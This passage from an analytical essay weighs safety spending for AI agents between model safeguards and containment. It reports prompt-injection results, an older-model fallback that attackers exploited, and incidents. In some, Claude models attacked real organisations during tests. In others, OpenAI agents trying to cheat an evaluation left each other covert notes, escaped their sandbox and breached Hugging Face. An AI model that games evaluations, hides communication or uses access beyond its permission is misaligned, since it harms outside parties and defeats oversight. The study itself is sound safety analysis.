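Rules and judges failed almost independently in this test, but they may not elsewhere. The rules' developers tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the third collection, which covered areas they didn't target, such as cloud security. In a further test on an outside collection, every gate failed most of the time, and rules and judges came only about halfway to failing independently. No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests,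 and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

It is also unclear why the judges overlap so much. Depending on the method, the difficulty of the actions explained between 32% and 62% of their correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with seven safeguards against jailbreaks. They could not show that any pair failed independently, or that similar mechanisms caused the overlap. They found that measuring the safeguards separately and combining the results made the whole system look safer than it was. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, adding a learned safeguard to a model can improve protection, but attackers can exploit the same kinds of weaknesses in both.

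How much a safeguard adds also depends on the model it protects. Against the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's probes helped Opus 5 far more than Sonnet 5. Without probes, Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5, so the few attacks that still succeeded against it may have been ones that probes also tend to miss. Or the probes may work less well on Sonnet 5. Either way, a developer that expected Sonnet 5 to get the same percentage reduction as Opus 5 would overestimate the benefit about fourfold.

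### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether different methods of making a model safe fail in the same cases. In their example, ten methods each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten methods would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, this would happen one time in ten, which is worse than using a single method that fails 1% of the time.

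One paper compares seven safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and tasks on which checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Three of the cheapest methods to adopt have almost the same weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three, so a developer that already relies on one of these methods should expect little extra protection against those five from adding another.

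Other combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, both could fail for the same reason only if the model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

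The comparison rests on judgement rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It also counts failure conditions without estimating how likely each one is, so two methods that share only one could still often fail together if that condition is likely. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other external controls, but consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently from training. That favours pairing a trained model with containment.

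### When a safeguard opens a way in

Adding protection can increase risk. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. An added guard can introduce a fault that defeats the rest of the system, for instance by helping thieves from the inside. Guards may also leave the work to one another, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three effects in a simplified security system, and the results supported two of them, including the fault that defeats the rest of the system.

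A safeguard in Claude Fable 5.1 caused a problem of the first kind. When a classifier suspects that a request involves a cyberattack, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Legitimate users still get an answer, and criminals get help only from a less capable model. But Opus 4.8 is also easier to mislead with hidden instructions.

Anthropic's tests in September 2026 included this fallback for the first time, along with a similar one that sends suspicious biology requests to Opus 5. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 without safeguards against prompt injection.

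| Test | Share passed to an older model | Successful attacks through an older model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | All | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Coding, original attacker | 95% | All | 0 of 369 requests |
| Browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 runs | 4 of 5,471 runs |

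The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, and every success came through Opus 4.8. The attacks worked on nearly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. In the browser, attacks worked in about 12% of the attempts that switched to an older model and about 0.9% of the others.

The fallback did no harm on the Gray Swan benchmark. The results probably differ because the original coding attacker and the browser attacks came from tests on older Claude models, and the fallback gave them such a model to attack.

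The zeros for Fable 5.1 call for some caution, because the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. The most dangerous attacks may have been the most likely to trigger the switch, so the test doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. Still, attacks succeeded directly against both Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the same coding test, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is more resistant than either.

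Anthropic found a smaller effect in its automated tests of general behaviour. Fable 5.1, which falls back to older models for some requests, scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model without the fallbacks. The older models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic points out that the older models are also less able to help a wrongdoer.

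In the loss equation, the fallback can raise P(*M*) for misuse but lower *D*, which may be a good trade. For prompt injection, it raises P(*M*) but does little to lower *D*, because a stolen password is worth the same whichever model sends it. A developer that tested the classifier only against misuse would miss this added risk.

Both the classifier and the fallback belong to the model layer, so containment could still have limited what a misled Opus 4.8 could reach. Containment can also have shared weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents all had access to the same package service.

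### Removing a shared cause or adding a different layer

*SAGE* (2026) proposes a design for layered guardrails and proves a limit on the benefit of extra layers. If a fraction *γ* of attacks defeats every layer through a common cause, adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the joint failure rate below *γ*.

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. A common cause makes both miss the same 0.1% of attacks, and their other failures are independent. About 0.108% of attacks then get past both layers, almost the same as if their failures had a correlation of 0.1. Halving one layer's other failures would reduce this figure by 4%, while halving the failures from the common cause would reduce it by 46%, so a developer should be willing to pay about twelve times as much for the second improvement.

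If spending on the model or containment doesn't affect a common cause of failure, that cause adds the same amount to the loss however the developer divides money between the two, so it doesn't change the best split. But the developer can also spend money on reducing the common cause. When choosing one purchase at a time, the developer should compare the next improvement to the model, the next improvement to containment and the next reduction in the common cause, and choose whichever lowers the total loss most.

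The obvious way to improve Fable 5.1's safety is to use a more resistant fallback model. If Sonnet 5 had answered the requests that went to Opus 4.8, and had resisted them as well as it did in its own test, the stronger attacker would have succeeded in about 13% of attempts instead of 57%. Adding probes to the existing setup achieved almost exactly the same result. The Sonnet 5 figure is a rough estimate, since the requests that trigger the classifier may be harder to resist than average. Anthropic would also have to be satisfied that Sonnet 5 was safe to use for suspected cyberattacks. Refusing the requests that went to Opus 4.8 would have prevented every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test, but would have left about 64% of requests unanswered.

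Some causes of failure shared by the model and its containment are cheap to remove, such as an agent's permission to edit its own security settings. A less visible one arises when a single AI model writes, reviews and tests the containment code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that this can produce defects that no stage is well placed to notice. A developer can reduce that risk by having people or an unrelated model do the testing, although the study of twelve models suggests that changing models removes only part of the overlap.

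Other shared causes cannot be removed. A model and a classifier that both have to interpret an attacker's text will probably always share some weaknesses. In such cases, money is better spent on a layer that works differently, even if it fails more often on its own. If a model fails on 1% of attacks, adding a classifier that also fails on 1%, with a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, lets 0.109% of attacks through both layers. Adding an independent control that fails on 5% lets through 0.05%, and this control would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached 10.9%.

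A developer can decide between the two purchases by running the same attacks against both layers and tracing the cause of each joint failure, as Anthropic did with the fallback. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers already search for common failures in this way and change their designs to remove them. If most joint failures have one cause, the developer should fix that cause first. If they have many unrelated causes, a different kind of layer is likely to stop more of the failures.

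## How attackers and users respond to the spending

The loss equation multiplies the number of attacks by the chance that each one succeeds. The calculations so far have kept the number and type of attacks fixed as defences improved. But attackers change their methods when an attack stops working, and people tend to give a safer agent more access. Both responses affect how much a developer's safety spending reduces losses.

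### Attackers move to the cheapest opening

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 attacks a year, half of them hidden in web pages and half in software packages, and 1% of each kind succeed. The developer expects ten breaches a year. Training then halves the success rate of the web-page attacks. If the attackers carry on as before, breaches fall to 7.5 a year. If they all switch to software packages, there are still ten breaches a year, the same as without the training.

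Something similar happened to British banks when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but criminals adapted quickly (Böhme and Moore, 2010). They kept cloning British cards and used them to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Losses from purchases made without the physical card also rose far above the banks' forecasts.

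A developer should therefore expect to gain at most the improvement measured on a given surface. The 92% fall in successful coding attacks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 doesn't cover flaws that let a project's files run code without involving the model. If attackers can switch freely between routes, the next dollar should go to the route that is easiest to attack, whichever layer protects it. If they can't, because they have access to only one route or don't know about the others, the earlier calculations still hold.

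### Waiting for attacks to reveal the weak points

Böhme and Moore's model, the iterated weakest link, covers a defender who faces many possible attacks, each with its own defence. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack costs, while the attacker knows the true cost. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

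Their example has 25 attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that to cost $1,000 more. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The table compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more later. Each cell gives the number of defences bought at the start, the share of rounds with an attack, and the return on the security spending.

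| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance to buy | Can add defences later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11; 0%; 51.5% | 11; 0%; 51.5% |
| 1 | 12; 2.4%; 31.2% | 9; 6.1%; 52.8% |
| 4 | 0; 100%; none | 7; 15.7%; 35.2% |
| 8 | 0; 100%; none | 3; 32.7%; 18.9% |

With exact estimates, blocking the eleven cheapest attacks is enough, because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake. With a little uncertainty, a defender that can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to buy, but it earns a better return because it spends less on blocking attacks that would never have come. With a lot of uncertainty, the defender with only one chance to buy defences buys none, because it can't tell which ones it needs.

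Waiting makes sense only if the defender can survive the first attacks and respond quickly. It is a bad plan when an attack could extract instructions for making a weapon, because the developer can't take them back. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, so the best strategy for a company may still leave its customers or the public worse off.

Böhme and Moore found that when uncertainty is moderate, large initial costs for defences make it better to buy more protection at the start. This suggests treating the model and its containment differently. A developer can add a classifier for a new jailbreak after it appears, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but moving a product into a virtual machine means redesigning the product. The developer should probably settle the main parts of its containment before release and keep some of the model-layer budget for attacks it hasn't seen yet.

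Defenders can also benefit from reducing their uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the same model to security work during product development, which helps the defender learn more about the product's weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender who can wait raises its return from 35.2% to 52.8% by reducing the uncertainty from 4 to 1, and the share of rounds with an attack falls from 15.7% to 6.1%. Testing an agent with simulated attacks before release has a similar benefit, and the results also help the developer decide which layer to spend on.

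### A race to find the same flaw

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. The defender moves first, and the attacker then decides how hard to try.

Both sides are looking for the same vulnerability. The defender finds it at a rate *m*, so the search takes 1/*m* units of time on average. An attacker who makes an effort *a* finds it at a rate *ra*, where *r* is the attacker's search productivity. If the defender finds it first, it fixes the flaw and no harm follows. If the attacker does, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/*μ* on average. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time the system is compromised (*v* stood for vulnerability in the Gordon–Loeb model) and pays *c* for each unit of effort. The expected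 profit is

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The very first bit of effort brings in *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit. If that is no more than *c*, attacking never pays. Attacks therefore stop when

*mμ* ≥ *θ*, where *θ* = *vr*/*c*

Otherwise the attacker increases its effort until one more unit would bring in only what it costs, which happens when *ra* + *m* = √(*θm*/*μ*). Substituting this into the attacker's chance of winning the race, *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), gives

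chance of compromise = 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)

expected compromised time = (1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)) / *μ*

This example uses *θ* = 100, *m* = 4 and *μ* = 9. If time is measured in years, the defender needs three months on average to find the flaw and about six weeks to repair a compromised system. The table shows the effect of the defender doubling either rate.

| Defender's rates | Chance of compromise if the attacker's effort stays the same | Chance if the attacker responds | Expected compromised time if the attacker responds |
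|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4, *μ* = 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.044 (16 days) |
| Discovery doubled, *m* = 8 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.017 (6 days) |
| Repair doubled, *μ* = 18 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.008 (3 days) |

Faster repair makes a break-in less profitable, so the attacker tries less hard and succeeds less often. A developer that assumed the attacker's effort was fixed would conclude that repair does not affect the chance of compromise. Doubling either rate has the same effect on that chance, but doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each compromise.

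The attacker's response helps the defender here, whereas it cancelled the benefit in the example with web pages and software packages. The difference is that this game has only one opening, so a discouraged attacker can only give up. If there were several openings, the attacker might move to another one, and the gains in the table would be too high.

Better defences can also make attackers try harder at first. With *μ* = 9, raising *m* from 1 to 2.8 leads the attacker to work 19% harder because it has to race a faster defender. But its chance of success falls from 70% to 50%. So a rise in attempted attacks is not good evidence that a defence is failing.

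### What deterrence costs

Suppose one more unit of discovery costs the same as one more unit of repair. Starting from *m* = 4 and *μ* = 9, the cheapest way to stop the attacks is to raise both rates to 10, which takes seven units. Raising discovery alone would take 7.1 units, and raising repair alone would take 16. Repair alone costs so much more because only the product of the two rates matters, and discovery starts out lower.

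In this example, stopping the attacks completely is worth the price only if a full unit of compromised time would cost the defender at least 200 times as much as a unit of discovery or repair. If it would cost 150 times as much, the defender should raise discovery to about 5.8 and repair to about 9.7, and accept a 25% chance of compromise. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, which also includes a strategic attacker, finds that the best level of spending can jump as a system's initial vulnerability changes. A small error in measuring that vulnerability could lead to a large error in the budget.

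Cheaper repair doesn't necessarily make compromises rarer. When buying both capabilities is worthwhile but deterring the attacker is not, a lower repair price leads the defender to buy more repair and less discovery, and the product of the two stays the same. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender that could buy only discovery and a defender that could buy both had the same 58% chance of compromise. The expected compromised time was 0.58 for the first and 0.25 for the second, a benefit that a developer counting only incidents would miss.

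All these results assume that the attacker earns money steadily for as long as the system is compromised. That may be true of someone who rents out a hijacked computer, but not of someone who wants one set of passwords, like the researcher in Anthropic's phishing exercise, who needed only a single transfer. If the attacker gains a fixed amount *G* immediately, the same calculation shows that attacks stop when *m* ≥ *Gr*/*c*, regardless of the speed of repair. Spending on quick repair may still reduce the damage from such thefts, but it won't deter them.

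The attacker also has to know how good the defences are, since an attacker who underestimates them will attack anyway. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data on real attacks.

### Where the two layers enter the game

The division between discovery and repair only partly matches the division between the model layer and containment. Testers look for weaknesses in both layers, and a repair can belong to either, since it can be more safety training, a new filter or a narrower set of tool permissions.

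The layers fit more naturally into *θ*, which equals *vr*/*c*. A model that resists manipulation makes the attacker's search less productive, which lowers *r*. Containment that puts files or credentials out of reach lowers *v*, the attacker's gain. With *m* = 4 and *μ* = 9, halving either *v* or *r* reduces *θ* from 100 to 50 and the chance of compromise from 0.40 to 0.15.

If containment also halves what the developer loses, for example by giving the agent access to half as many customer records, the expected loss falls by 81%, compared with 62% from halving *r*. Controls that make a break-in less valuable to a strategic attacker both limit the damage and discourage the attempt, but this applies only to things the attacker wants. A rule against deleting files protects the developer from an expensive accident but doesn't make the system less attractive to a thief.

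### Returns to covering more kinds of attack

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study a developer whose filters must recognise a harmful request in many disguises. The developer has limited effort to spread over the disguises, and the attacker uses whichever disguise the filters recognise least well.

In the simplest version, effort spent on one disguise doesn't help against any other, so the developer can do no better than spread its effort evenly. If there are 30 disguises and enough effort to cover ten of them completely, the filters stop a third of the attacks on a given subject. With 300 disguises, the same effort stops about 3%. Returns are constant in this version because each extra unit of effort stops the same number of attacks.

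Constant returns of this kind can make the rule for the split fail, as Willemson's function can. With 30 disguises, the first unit of effort removes about 3% of the remaining failures, and the thirtieth removes all that are left. If both layers worked like this, dividing the money evenly would be the worst choice.

In a more realistic version, protection against one disguise partly carries over to others, up to a limit. Wu and colleagues conclude that each extra unit of effort then achieves less than the one before, because a developer adds the most widely useful protection first. But their proof shows only that an extra unit never achieves more than the last, which still allows constant returns, and it keeps the mix of attacks fixed instead of letting the attacker choose again. Their conclusion does match Li and colleagues' measurements in teams of agents, where screening the most dangerous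 fifth of the channels achieved nearly as much as screening all of them.

The number of attacks each repair blocks can matter more than the size of the budget. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for the number of rounds testers need if they try one attack at random from a fixed set in each round. If 1,000 attacks work and each repair blocks only the attack found, testers need about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, they need about 29. Both figures assume that repairs last, but later training can undo them, so developers have to keep testing for old attacks as well as new ones.

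### When a finance model abandons detection

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a more drastic result. Their defender divides a budget *B* between detection, which gets *s*, and prevention, which gets the rest. By prevention they mean removing a permission or imposing a hard limit, such as a cap on the size of trades. It is therefore closer to containment than to trained resistance. The remaining risk is

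*be*^(−*s*) + *K*(1 + *δs*)*e*^(−2(*B* − *s*))

The first term is harm that the defender can reverse, which starts at *b* and falls as the defender spends more on detection. The second is irreversible catastrophe. *K* measures the attacker's capability, and *δ* measures how strongly detection pushes attackers towards harm that nobody can detect in time. The whole budget should go to prevention when

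*K* ≥ *be*^(2*B*) / (2 + *δ*)

With *b* = 1, *δ* = 1 and *B* = 2, detection should get 41% of the budget when *K* is 1, 18% when *K* is 5, and nothing once *K* reaches the threshold of 18.2. A larger budget raises the threshold steeply, to about 134 when *B* is 3, because the defender can afford enough prevention and still have money left for detection.

Most of this result comes from the assumption that detection cannot stop an irreversible action. Without any push towards undetectable harm (*δ* = 0), the threshold rises only from 18.2 to 27.3. The assumption is reasonable for a monitor that reviews payments after a bank has made them, but less so for a classifier like Anthropic's auto mode, which can block a command before it runs. The model therefore supports hard limits over late detection, but it doesn't show that a developer should stop paying for learned safeguards.

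The formula also assumes that prevention both removes the opportunity for an attack and makes the target less attractive, which is why its exponent contains a 2. Nagaraj and Lee describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

In the paper's model, attackers respond to better detection by redirecting their effort, not reducing it. Suppose two routes are equally profitable, and better detection cuts the return on one of them by 63%. With moderately declining returns to effort (an exponent of 0.5 in the formula), the other route's share of the effort rises from 50% to 88%, and the harm done through it rises by 33%. Total harm still falls by 25%, so displacement cancels only part of the benefit in this example.

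In Majumdar and Chavan's game, faster discovery can make attackers give up. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, better detection only redirects them, and reducing their effort requires prevention. Criminals who want money may leave a well-defended company for an easier one, so from that company's point of view, Majumdar and Chavan's game may describe them better. A spy who wants one company's secrets is more likely to keep trying.

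Better detection can also be a reason to spend more on prevention. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who first protects a group of computers and later cleans up any that an attacker compromises. More accurate sensors direct the clean-up money to the right machines, so the defender can hold back less for clean-up and spend more on prevention. But the model leaves out the cost of the sensors. It also keeps the strength of the attack fixed, so it doesn't cover deterrence or displacement.

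### Users stop reading permission requests

Users can also respond to a safeguard in ways that make it nearly worthless. According to Anthropic's figures from May 2026, Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

Anthropic has also tested how many dangerous requests people miss. According to Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

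If people and the classifier fail independently, asking a person to review every command the classifier allows would reduce the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to about 9.5%, a small gain for so many interruptions. People pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so a developer that wants human review will probably get more from it by asking people to review plans.

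Sandboxing can help users stay alert. It cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, so a session that would have produced 100 requests now produces about 16, well below the 50 after which the testers missed nearly every dangerous command. Spending on containment can therefore also improve human review, although even alert testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands.

Users can also avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox needs extra configuration for each new capability, and that the alternative was a setting that turns off every request. If a developer chooses the strictest design, some users may switch it off, and a weaker safeguard that they leave on could prevent more harm.

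Experienced users let Claude Code act without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. This way of supervising may use their attention better than approving each step. Anthropic warns that it works only if users notice when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as its commands become more complex and as people run several agents at once.

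### Wider access for safer models

Better safeguards also change how much access people will give a model. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which made its developers more productive. Anthropic says it would have refused to give that access a year earlier.

Wider access raises *D*, the damage in the loss equation, and can cancel the benefit of a better model. If training halves the chance that an attack misleads the model, and the developer then grants access that raises the average damage by 40%, the expected loss falls by 30% instead of 50%. If the damage doubles, the loss doesn't fall. After an improvement as large as the 92% drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the damage would have to grow more than twelvefold to cancel the gain.

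People also let agents work unsupervised for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more or found longer tasks for it.

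Economists and safety researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. Some of the data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

Later research has challenged the idea that people cancel out the benefits of safety measures. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive more carelessly. *Risky Business* (Hedlund, 2000) suggested that people are more likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure,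 when it affects them, when they have something to gain from taking more risk, and when they are free to do so.

Companies that use AI agents often meet all four conditions. They can read about a new model's resistance to attack, get more useful work from it by giving it more access, and set its permissions themselves. Compensation may therefore be stronger for agents than for seat belts, although nobody seems to have measured it. When an administrator fixes the agent's permissions, employees have much less freedom to compensate. Containment keeps this advantage over training only if the administrator doesn't loosen the limits when a better model arrives.

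The extra access also has value. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though some of that gap may be because more active teams adopt it first. It may be sensible for a company to accept more risk in exchange for more work. It should then count the extra work as part of the return on its safety spending, and use the higher level of damage when it calculates the expected loss.

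## Which layer holds up as models become more capable

Users give agents more access as models improve, and Anthropic notes that an agent's potential blast radius grows with its capabilities. Larger potential losses are a reason to spend more on safety, but they don't favour either layer, because the size of the loss cancels out of the rule for the split. Greater capability should change the split only if it changes the percentage of remaining failures that the next dollar spent on either layer removes.

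### How capability could move the split

The worked example gave 3 of 10 budget units to the model and 7 to containment. The table shows how that split would change under several possible effects of greater capability.

| Effect of greater capability | Best split (model / containment) |
|---|---|
| The damage doubles | 3 / 7 |
| Containment fails twice as often at every level of spending | 3 / 7 |
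| Containment's returns decline faster (*β* falls from 2 to 1) | 5 / 5 |
| Containment's failure rate can't fall below 5% | 5.7 / 4.3 |
| Containment's failure rate can't fall below 20% | 7.3 / 2.7 |

Better attackers can be a reason to spend less on containment if the flaws they exploit are ones that no affordable amount of work would remove, but containment deserves more money if the developer could have fixed the flaws cheaply. A sandbox escape is little help in deciding how to divide spending between the model and its containment until someone has worked out which kind of flaw allowed it.

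### Whether better models resist better

Successful attacks fell by roughly 90% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This trend could plausibly continue because a model that understands its task better is more likely to notice when an injected instruction doesn't serve the user's purpose. Developers pay to improve that understanding anyway because customers want it.

An improvement of this kind costs the safety budget nothing, so it isn't a return on safety spending. It lowers the model's failure rate but doesn't change the split between spending on robustness and spending on containment, unless it also changes what additional safety training achieves.

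But attackers can use better models too, and Opus 5's good result in the coding test disappeared when Gray Swan used its stronger attacker. To show that models' defenses are improving faster than the attacks on them, a developer would have to test each new model against attacks written with the help of an equally new model.

A capable model can also cause harm without an attacker, by finding a way to reach its goal that nobody foresaw, as several models did in 2026.

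### Three Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, the earliest from April, a Claude model broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

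Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs. These runs yielded credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

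The newest model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the application as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic considers this sequence consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 fits the pattern poorly because it reached the right conclusion and then found reasons to reject it. A model that reasons better may therefore also be better at justifying what it was about to do. All three models also had a false statement in their instructions, which safety training can't correct. Anthropic thinks a prompt explaining which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and such a prompt costs almost nothing.

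Either layer's failure rate would depend on how many runs had both an open connection and a reason to use it, so six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure that rate. The models had been through their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany released versions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

### Cheaper proofs that software is correct

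A more capable model is no better at getting past an enforced limit that has no mistakes in it. But most limits are enforced by software, and a more capable model is better at finding mistakes in software. Whether containment holds up as models become more capable therefore depends on whether developers make fewer mistakes or find them before the models do.

Formal verification is one way to do that. Engineers state a property that a program should have, such as never reading outside its own memory, and construct a mathematical proof that the program has it. Another program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all inputs within its scope, including those no attacker has thought of yet, so being cleverer doesn't help an attacker violate that property. The main obstacle has been the labor required. It took 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel built for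 high security.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it doesn't establish that the library does what its users want. The seL4 proof goes much further than these 123 because it shows that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires. But the new proofs give a useful guarantee for ordinary components that nobody would have spent years verifying.

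In the rule for the split, a lower price for the same protection raises *b*, the constant that measures how much early spending on containment achieves. If containment became ten times cheaper in the worked example, its best share would rise only from 7 units to 7.3, but the remaining loss would fall from 1/256 to about 1/20,000 of its starting value. Cheap verification would therefore make the existing containment budget much more effective without justifying a much larger one. The exception is when proofs remove flaws that had kept containment's failure rate from falling below a certain level, which would justify a bigger share.

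Proofs also don't cover many of the ways containment fails. A proof about a library would not have closed the connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open, and it can't correct a rule that permits too much. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an agent with permission to use a gym's booking service but no limit on whose reservation it could act on. Even a flawless sandbox would have let that agent act on other people's reservations, because the rule permitted it.

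### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents faced a stronger boundary than Anthropic's and broke through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report trace the breach to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software package service, one of the few things they could reach outside their sandboxes.

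| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes through the package service, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later response didn't know its significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | An alert led staff to the test, and they decided it need not stop |
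| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials, restricted requests and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and disclosed its role |

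The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers lost no data. OpenAI delayed its main training runs and stopped all work with the research model that had caused most of the damage.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the break-in. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the intrusion added nothing to their scores.

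Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it was stuck, would have been among the cheapest ways to prevent the misbehavior. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward such reports. In the loss equation, these measures lower *λ*, the number of occasions on which a model has reason to misbehave.

The incident counts against the idea that models gain good judgement as they become more capable. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training rewarded some of the cheating. The agents behind the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer.

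But much of the model layer was missing. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers, standard instructions and automatic reviewer to measure what the models could do. In a test designed after the incident, restoring the production instructions and agent software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI was already monitoring agents' written reasoning on many training runs, but not in this evaluation. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it checked this after it knew what had happened. Because the incident tested containment almost alone, it can't show how often the two layers would have failed together.

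Staff also have to act on alerts. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, points to the June decision and to Anthropic's admission that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of serious misbehaviour and staff act on half of the warnings, stopping 45% of it. Improving the monitor to 99% would raise that to 49.5%, while getting staff to act on 90% of warnings would raise it to 81%.

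### Agents that share what they find

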